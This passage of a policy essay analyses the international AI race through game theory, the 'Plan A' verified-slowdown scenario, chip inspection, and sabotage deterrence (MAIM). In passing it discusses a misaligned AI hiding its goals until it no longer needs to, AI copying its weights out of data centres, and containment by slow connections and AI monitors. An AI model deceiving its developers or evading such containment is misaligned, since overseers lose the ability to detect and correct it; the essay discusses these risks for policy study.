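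These outcomes are so stark because of the assumption that a lead can only grow. If followers can steal or copy the leader's models, they may never fall hopelessly behind, which gives them less reason to attack. Amadori and colleagues find the future much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. They still expect problems in that case, such as new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power.

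The model also leaves out international coordination by assumption. It gives countries a reason to want an agreement, but they can't use it to predict whether their rivals would keep one.

### From a shared loss to a reason to hold back

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, even though both would be better off if neither did. So to show that a state should hold back, one has to show more than that racing is worse for both sides. One has to show that racing is a bad reply to a rival that holds back, and that the rival is likely enough to hold back.

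Katja Grace, an AI researcher, was early to argue that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she pointed out that racing can be a bad choice even for the winner, if the AI it builds is likely to destroy it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four sets of payoffs to show how their arguments change the game. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

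| Argument added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never worse |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The danger of racing lowers the payoff when both sides race, but the game stays a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the prize then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to justify racing.

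The game becomes a stag hunt only when the value of mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. This makes the argument partly circular, because the payoffs are supposed to help determine whether rivals can cooperate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt more directly. Misalignment, misuse and preventive war threaten a country that races alone as well as two countries that race each other. If these risks lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the second row would already be a stag hunt, without any extra benefit from cooperation. Extinction may also be much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility they mention but set aside. If that also pushed the payoff for mutual racing below 0, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

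Even in a stag hunt, a state needs some assurance that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the final row of the table above, that chance must be more than 33 percent.

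But Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States would need much more assurance that China would hold back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which the United States considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will therefore go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would do the same.

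The required confidence is so high because the example leaves out war and domestic takeover. The earlier calculation gave the United States a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three dangers. At those odds, it should hold back once it was more than 51 percent sure that China would too. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how large these dangers are, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

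### How the critics of racing reply

Katzke and Futerman reply that imperfect inspection can be enough, because in a stag hunt each side only has to be confident enough that the other will cooperate. They accept that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most military AI, because it would need enormous data centres and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it.

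This reply is less convincing if superintelligence grows out of commercial AI. Amodei describes companies whose current models already help build their successors, so inspectors might have to separate permitted from forbidden research within the same laboratory. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms could also reduce the need for enormous data centres. Roussel and colleagues' model is fairly favourable to a moratorium, but they warn that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could make it impractical.

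Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because a state can influence its rival's choice.

This reply can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the rival sees the state's choice before making its own. With the payoffs in the second row of the table, holding back is better if it makes the rival more than 33 percentage points more likely to hold back too. For example, if the rival would hold back 60 percent of the time when the state holds back and 20 percent of the time when it races, holding back has an expected payoff of 1.8 and racing 1.6. With the first row's payoffs, racing would still be better, at 2.4. The danger of racing therefore matters even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it reduces how much influence a state needs over its rival for holding back to be the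 better choice.

The critics disagree about how much enforcement an agreement would need. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need little, because no rational state would want to break it and the prospect of war would discourage the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong, and admit that few concrete proposals for them exist. Their caution seems wiser, because a state that sees the race as a stag hunt can't be sure that its rival does, and a rival that sees a prisoner's dilemma will cheat unless it expects a penalty.

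Rivals can take some steps without trusting each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research could make the eventual winner's AI safer even if the race continued. The main risk, based on Stafford and colleagues' model, is that a small improvement in safety can lead a cautious state to deploy an AI that is still dangerous.

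## The proposal for a verified slowdown

Two states can share safety research while they go on racing, but to slow down together, each has to know what the other is doing with its computers. The most detailed account of how that might work is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues published in July 2026 as a sequel to *AI 2027*. It follows one policy, Plan A, year by year, with supplements on inspection, hidden projects and economics. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

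American leaders in the scenario make only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, states this openly. The scenario can therefore help readers judge whether Plan A would hold up if the United States chose it, but it can't show that the United States would choose it.

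### How the deal comes about

In this scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. A run of alarming new models has convinced Washington that it is losing control, but analysts still warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The new president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because its leaders have similar fears about AI, and because they are losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

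Kokotajlo described the deal's four principles in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The parties would gain time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself, make AI research public, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also keep new computing power easy to destroy, so that if the deal collapsed, everyone would return to roughly where they started. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could check the results.

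One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China would feel desperate enough to sign. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. One of the scenario's authors replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but a deal requires both governments to want one at the same time. The pact in Stafford and Trager's example had a similar weakness, since it worked only when the leader was exactly two discoveries ahead.

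Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries to bargain too, demanding security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits.

Plan A puts the chance that something like its scenario happens at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. Greenblatt thinks even a poor version of the plan would help, because inspection and published research would achieve much of its purpose.

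### Counting and inspecting the chips

Inspectors have to find out what the declared chips are doing and whether anyone has undeclared ones.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few manufacturers can make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check.

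Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records. By the scenario's estimate, they could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips this way.

The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where the rival's auditors would install monitoring devices and check them for tampering. According to Astral Codex Ten, the devices would probably take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would later add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

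Inspectors could ignore personal computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run on scattered machines has been about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. Training a leading model this way would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

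### Published research and a rising ceiling

Under Plan A, companies continue to train and sell AI. They must publish nearly everything about how they train it, but they keep their models' weights secret and their customers' conversations private. Outsiders can then spot unsafe methods, and safety researchers can build on each other's work. A company or government would also find it much harder to train an AI secretly loyal to its leaders.

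Publication also makes it less profitable to look for better algorithms, because competitors can copy them at once. The scenario treats this as a benefit, since it favors improving AI through more chips, which inspectors can count, over improving it through better software. With plenty of computing power, developers also have less need for efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

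The two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. They raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts.

Life would still change very fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for computing power to stop it from more than doubling in any year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend".

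The pause would come when AI reaches expert level because the authors think people could still contain such an AI even if it were misaligned. Data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the AI did and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

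### Why 2040 instead of 2030

Kokotajlo thinks a few months of safety work would not be enough. A misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on testing a system and fixing whatever goes wrong. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design.

He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. But if they first made expert-level AI trustworthy, a billion copies of it working at 100 times human speed might solve it in a few years. If alignment remained unsolved, the plan would allow the pause to continue.

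Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project would have more time to succeed. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university train a dangerous AI. A long delay would also prolong other dangers that AI could reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

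The date is a compromise between these pressures, and the scenario's authors say they would change it if the balance changed.

### The plans it competes with

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises the four alternatives in the scenario:

- **Plan B** is to fight China, by sabotaging its AI projects to gain time.
- **Plan C** is to "burn the lead", spending the existing American head start on safety.
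- **Plan D** is to race to superintelligence.
- **Plan S** is to shut AI development down.

Plan C gives researchers only as much extra time as the lead allows, and Kokotajlo thinks they will need more than a year. Sabotage might lengthen the lead, but it could also start a war. One of the scenario's authors adds that under Plans B, C and D, fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI, and the public would see less of how they trained it. The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown but think it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

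AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopts it, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, his team's figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

### How far a hidden project could get

Even if investigators find 98.5 percent of the chips, a government could still secretly train AI on some of the rest. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese project that does this with computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research, so the hidden project has about 1/200 as much computing power as open research had before the deal.

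This branch assumes more cheating than the tracing estimate implies. With 8 percent of the world's computing power, China would have the equivalent of 16 million H100s, and 1.5 percent of that is 240,000. The hidden project in the branch has about twice that.

The project would still be slow. Its AI would be expected to match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044, more than a decade after the deal begins. By 2040, inspectors in the scenario are also expected to have better tools, including reliable lie detectors, which would make it very hard to keep such a project secret. Kokotajlo thinks such lie detectors are only about two-thirds likely under Plan A.

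The estimate depends heavily on how fast the project's algorithms improve. As a rough illustration, suppose the project has to make up the whole 200-fold shortage of computing power with better algorithms. This takes about 13 years if they become 1.5 times as efficient each year, but about five if they become three times as efficient each year, the pace that Aschenbrenner assumed. The hidden project is harmless for a decade only if the deal slows algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about the model and remains substantially uncertain about it.

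Some critics think a single discovery could make chip controls useless. If someone publishes an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres won't stop others from using it. These critics want governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other.

Kokotajlo replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, and might also backfire. If American and Chinese officials both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it secretly on a small number of chips. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a co-author of the scenario argues that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare, and sees no reason for Plan A to make them more common.

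That is some reassurance over ten years, but not over a much longer period. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no agreement of this kind can work once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

A cheater might also gain just by slowing the other side down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that under the plan China's share of the world's computing power rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent in 2040, while the American share falls from 80 to 35 percent. China also gets the published algorithms. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, even if its hidden project had achieved nothing.

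The United States would accept a loss partly to get China to agree. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of Chinese domination.

Inspection also makes cheating less tempting, even without a penalty. In the low-risk version of the worked game, racing against a restrained rival was worthwhile only if the racer was likely enough to win. A project with 1/200 of the computing power would probably win too rarely to make cheating worthwhile.

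### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Once inspectors report what a developer is doing, governments must decide whether to allow it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning after its release. The method would be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before release. Chinese regulators see no problem with it, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, shout and threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

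*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is an unsuitable way to settle disputes between governments that can wreck each other's economies, because each would want to know the rules before signing. It adds that radar can confirm a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous.

The scenario deliberately leaves out a detailed procedure. One author replies that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better proposal. This is a good reason for governments to prefer the deal to no deal. But a government that fears a rival will misuse its power may still refuse to sign.

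Even honest officials could make bad decisions, and more accurate inspections wouldn't prevent that. The scenario's discussion of how Plan A might fail describes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders who approve dangerous systems because they are too confident of success.

### Privacy, power and delayed benefits

The plan would let governments read most of what people ask AI to do, because inspectors need physical access to the data passing through the chips. It includes a promise that companies won't store some conversations. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the strictest version of that promise covers computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s, and a weaker version covers up to 100 million. Uses with no such protection could take the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s. The plan has no penalty for a government that abandons the privacy rules.

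One of the scenario's authors replies that the danger of surveillance is worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and that Plan A could still work with far more private use and without its ban on publishing the weights of new advanced models. This concession is useful because a government could accept the main restrictions on AI development and still demand stronger privacy, though a later government could take that protection away.

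The harm from delay depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. Astral Codex Ten argues that a cure for cancer could still arrive by 2035 under a slowdown, far sooner than most technology enthusiasts expect. A reader replies that if AI brings only ordinary inventions, the plan would delay them for no good reason. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. Race models describe how rivals behave, so they can't settle this disagreement about technology.

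### If the deal collapses

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres, which would make a later race more dangerous. Forethought compares them to dry tinder. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the final rush to superintelligence would be 25 times as fast as before the deal. If it failed in 2040, the rush would be about 600 times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year before the deal would take less than a day.

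A government could then cheat openly with its declared chips. It wouldn't need a decade if it could win before anyone stopped it. It could also use every dangerous technique that researchers had published and regulators had banned.

The plan would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, where the United States can destroy them. The chips also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep working. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centres. Each side keeps in storage about as much computing power as it had before the deal, so both can return to their original positions. New chip factories and robots must also be easy to destroy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

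Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, whereas both sides would keep theirs if China joined the race instead. The mutual destruction would also reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth. The American government can work this out in advance, so it may not believe the threat.

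The threat is more credible if China thinks the American project is likely to kill everyone. But China would have to believe this strongly enough to give up most of its new industry, possibly within days and on disputed evidence. Both countries' leaders would have to remain that afraid for a decade or more. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

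Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. A collapse of the slowdown would then be less dangerous, and governments could still allow more chips later. But better algorithms are more likely than chips to leak to hidden projects, and developers might have to rely sooner on AI whose reasoning people can't read.

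### Would a longer halt be safer?

Some critics would go further and destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. They think rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to negotiate a new deal if the first one failed.

Kokotajlo thinks stopping AI development might be as good as Plan A or better, but his main worry is a hidden project. In Plan A, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage, because everyone would already have expert-level AI. In a world that had stopped developing AI, the same cluster could give its owner a decisive advantage.

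Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, also favours a shutdown. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people working on alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

MIRI has proposed its own treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It argues that current training methods don't reliably produce aligned AI, and cites cases of models misbehaving in tests and in ordinary use. Like Plan A, the treaty would rely on the United States and China and on tracking chips. But it would halt the advance towards superintelligence and ban dangerous research, whereas Plan A would have developers publish their research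 and continue to expert-level AI. MIRI's researchers hope that people more worried about unemployment or misuse would also support a halt.

The choice between a halt and Plan A depends largely on how long a halt would last. Suppose a halt that holds prevents catastrophe, and one that fails leads to a race with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If Kokotajlo's 15 percent figure for Plan A is right, the halt is safer only if it has more than a 70 percent chance of holding. If the race would have a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, the halt needs more than an 83 percent chance of holding. A more dangerous race is a reason to stop, but it also makes it more important that the agreement holds.

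## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments might be able to slow each other's AI development without a formal agreement if each could threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any nuclear attacker can expect devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

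### Why the threat may already exist

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the situation states are already in and as one they should make more stable. They start from a motive for attack that Katzke and Futerman also described, which is that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival controls it. Americans may find this easier to accept with the roles reversed, as in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where China is close to building AI that improves itself and the United States has to respond.

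States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it.

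A state could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down.

To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage. Their main candidate is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that it alarmed rivals. Inspections and methods of verifying chips' locations could later replace some of the spying.

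### A game in three moves

A leader decides whether to race. Its rival watches and decides whether to sabotage the project. If the rival does, the leader decides whether to retaliate.

The payoffs are the same as in the worked game: 10 for winning, 1 for losing, 6 each if both hold back, and 0 each in a catastrophe, which here means war. If the sabotage works and the leader accepts it, the leader gets 4, because it has lost its investment, and the rival gets 5, because attacking has drawbacks. If the leader retaliates, war follows and both get 0.

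The players can reason backwards from the last move. After an attack, the leader would get 4 by accepting it and 0 by retaliating, so it would accept. The rival can therefore expect 5 from sabotaging the project and 1 from letting it succeed, so it would attack if the leader raced. The leader can then expect 4 from racing and 6 from holding back, so it holds back even though it doesn't trust its rival, and no attack takes place.

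This result assumes that the rival always notices the project and that sabotage always works. If the rival instead notices in time with probability d, its sabotage works with probability w, and the leader wins otherwise, then racing has an expected payoff of 10 − 6dw. The threat deters the leader only if dw is more than two-thirds. A rival with an 80 percent chance of noticing and an 80 percent chance of success falls just short, at 0.64. Fear of losing control strengthens deterrence a little. If racing also carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, dw has to exceed only 0.6.

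The rival must also be willing to risk war. How much risk it will accept depends on how bad it thinks losing the race would be. The figures below assume that sabotage works 80 percent of the time if it doesn't lead to war.

| Rival's payoff for losing the race | Highest risk of war at which sabotage is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as war) | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 76 percent |
| 4 | 17 percent |

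The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. This game has one whatever the payoffs, but two states that disagree about the payoffs may expect different equilibria.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence, with no obvious threshold |
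| Visibility | States can usually see missiles coming | Outsiders may miss a project or misjudge it |
| Attribution | The victim usually knows who attacked | Covert sabotage may be hard to trace |
| Timing | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Effect | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, and the target may rebuild |
| Loss of control | Weapons don't launch themselves | AI might act against its makers |
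| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have accepted any |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, conclude from differences like these that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant their argument to depend on the analogy. They argue that a state doesn't need to survive a first strike or identify an attacker to sabotage a project that frightens it. They think American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison.

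This reply deals with attribution and with surviving a first strike, but it doesn't make AI projects easier to see or stop. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

### Can a rival see the danger in time?

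A government watching from abroad can attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

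Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, but it needs a credible threat to get the inspections. The problem is only partly circular, since satellites can photograph a large data centre without anyone's permission. MIRI would therefore move the red line to earlier steps that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a leading model. However, this would also delay useful AI.

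Automated research is a poor red line because it happens gradually. A leader can take many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Amodei already describes AI systems that help build their successors, and nobody has bombed a data centre in response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an attack that shuts down a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each week may never produce such an event.

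The critics disagree about how fast AI will progress. MIRI worries that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence before a rival could react. Mazarr expects progress to be so gradual and uneven that no state will face a single decisive moment, which would leave little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the final stage lasting months to years. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that MAIM needs roughly that speed. If progress is much faster, the rival finds out too late, and if it is much slower, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth stopping.

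### Would sabotage stop a determined racer?

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can resume training from an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

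Even successful sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. In the game, their argument would raise the leader's payoff after sabotage from 4 to 6, the same as for holding back. Racing then can't leave the leader worse off unless it leads to war, so any chance of escaping sabotage makes racing worthwhile.

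Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't deter, because sabotage slows a racer down, protecting against it takes money and time, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay AI, but a weaker one of MAIM as a source of stability, since states would then have to carry out the attacks.

The threat also weakens as projects become harder to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney adds that the United States might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

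People who favour MAIM therefore have a reason to leave AI projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as one option. But weak security also helps thieves, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to protect the American lead from theft. Cheaper training could undermine MAIM too. A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that if algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide such a project far more easily.

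### The temptation to strike early

A state that expects to lose its chance to stop a rival has a reason to attack before it is sure the rival's project is a threat. Suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of working today, but only a 30 percent chance if the state waits until it knows what the project is for. If the project is harmless, leaving it alone is worth 6 and attacking it is worth 5. With the game's other payoffs and no danger of retaliation, attacking today is better if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the project is a bid for dominance. Almost two-thirds of the projects it attacks could then be harmless, and attacking would still be in its interest.

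The AI Frontiers article describes how the fear could reinforce itself, with each side planning to attack first because it expects the other to do the same. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could attack even if nobody had named the strategy. Discussing red lines in advance and starting with mild forms of sabotage should also limit the damage from a mistake. Keeping data centres vulnerable is harder to defend on these grounds, because it preserves the temptation to strike.

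The danger depends heavily on how much a state thinks it would lose. In his paper for Perry World House, James Fearon explains why he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. A threatened country can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks. Even against a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle bombs in or send them by underwater drone. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the race keeps its independence. Its payoff for losing might then be 4 instead of 1, which would lower the highest risk of war it should accept from 76 to 17 percent.

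Karl Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong. He also thinks China might not want to stop the American project. If Chinese leaders expect to copy the technology and put it to better use, sabotage would destroy something they hope to steal.

A leader can try to deter the saboteur in turn. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, and note that its 2018 nuclear policy already allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. In the game, this threat works if the rival puts the chance of war above 76 percent, and the leader then races and wins. But the threat is a bluff, because once an attack has happened, the leader does better to accept it than to retaliate. The two governments could each wrongly expect the other to back down.

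### What the threat would do to the pace of AI

If MAIM worked, it would slow down states that don't trust each other. Delaney puts the chance that it delays American AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and one reader who multiplied their own estimates got about 60 percent for milder sabotage and 17 percent for extreme forms.

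Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to an agreement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect violations and stop them. Plan A in *AI 2040* includes a similar threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, but uses it to enforce a treaty, with inspectors supplying the evidence. The most basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, so states have to rely on spies for evidence.

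The threat of sabotage could also make inspections harder to negotiate. An inspector's report might reassure a rival that a project is harmless, but it would also help the rival choose targets. States that fear sabotage have good reason to keep inspectors out and hide their chips, which would make it harder to verify any later slowdown.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development, and protect and disperse their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, and state that their strategy doesn't restrict the pace of progress. These plans would give a rival less reason to strike, but they would also remove whatever slowing effect the threat of sabotage has. Dispersing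 chips makes them harder for missiles to hit and for inspectors to count, so a government that may one day want a verified slowdown has a reason to keep its data centres large and visible, even if it rejects sabotage.

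## The case that the race is misdescribed

Proposals for protected leads, treaties and deterrence all assume that two countries are racing towards one goal and that whoever arrives first wins. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the US government treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Critics argue that talk of a race helps to create one, that China's government is mainly pursuing something else, and that there is no finish line because countries gain power from a technology by using it widely over many years. Each claim could be true without the others, and they don't all support the same policy.

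### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of an actual race to develop AI and of describing AI development as one. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and about conflict, and looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. They didn't deny that talk of a race had some basis. Research groups were already competing for scarce talent, and China had announced ambitious goals.

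The stag hunt shows how talk could have such an effect. In the worked game with middling risks, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 63 percent likely to do the same. Suppose two governments each put that chance at 80 percent. The expected payoff is then 4.9 for holding back and 4.44 for racing, so neither races. If alarming speeches lower both estimates to 50 percent, the payoffs fall to 3.25 for holding back and 3.6 for racing, so both race. Neither the technology nor what each government wants has changed, but each now sees its rival racing and concludes that the speeches were right.

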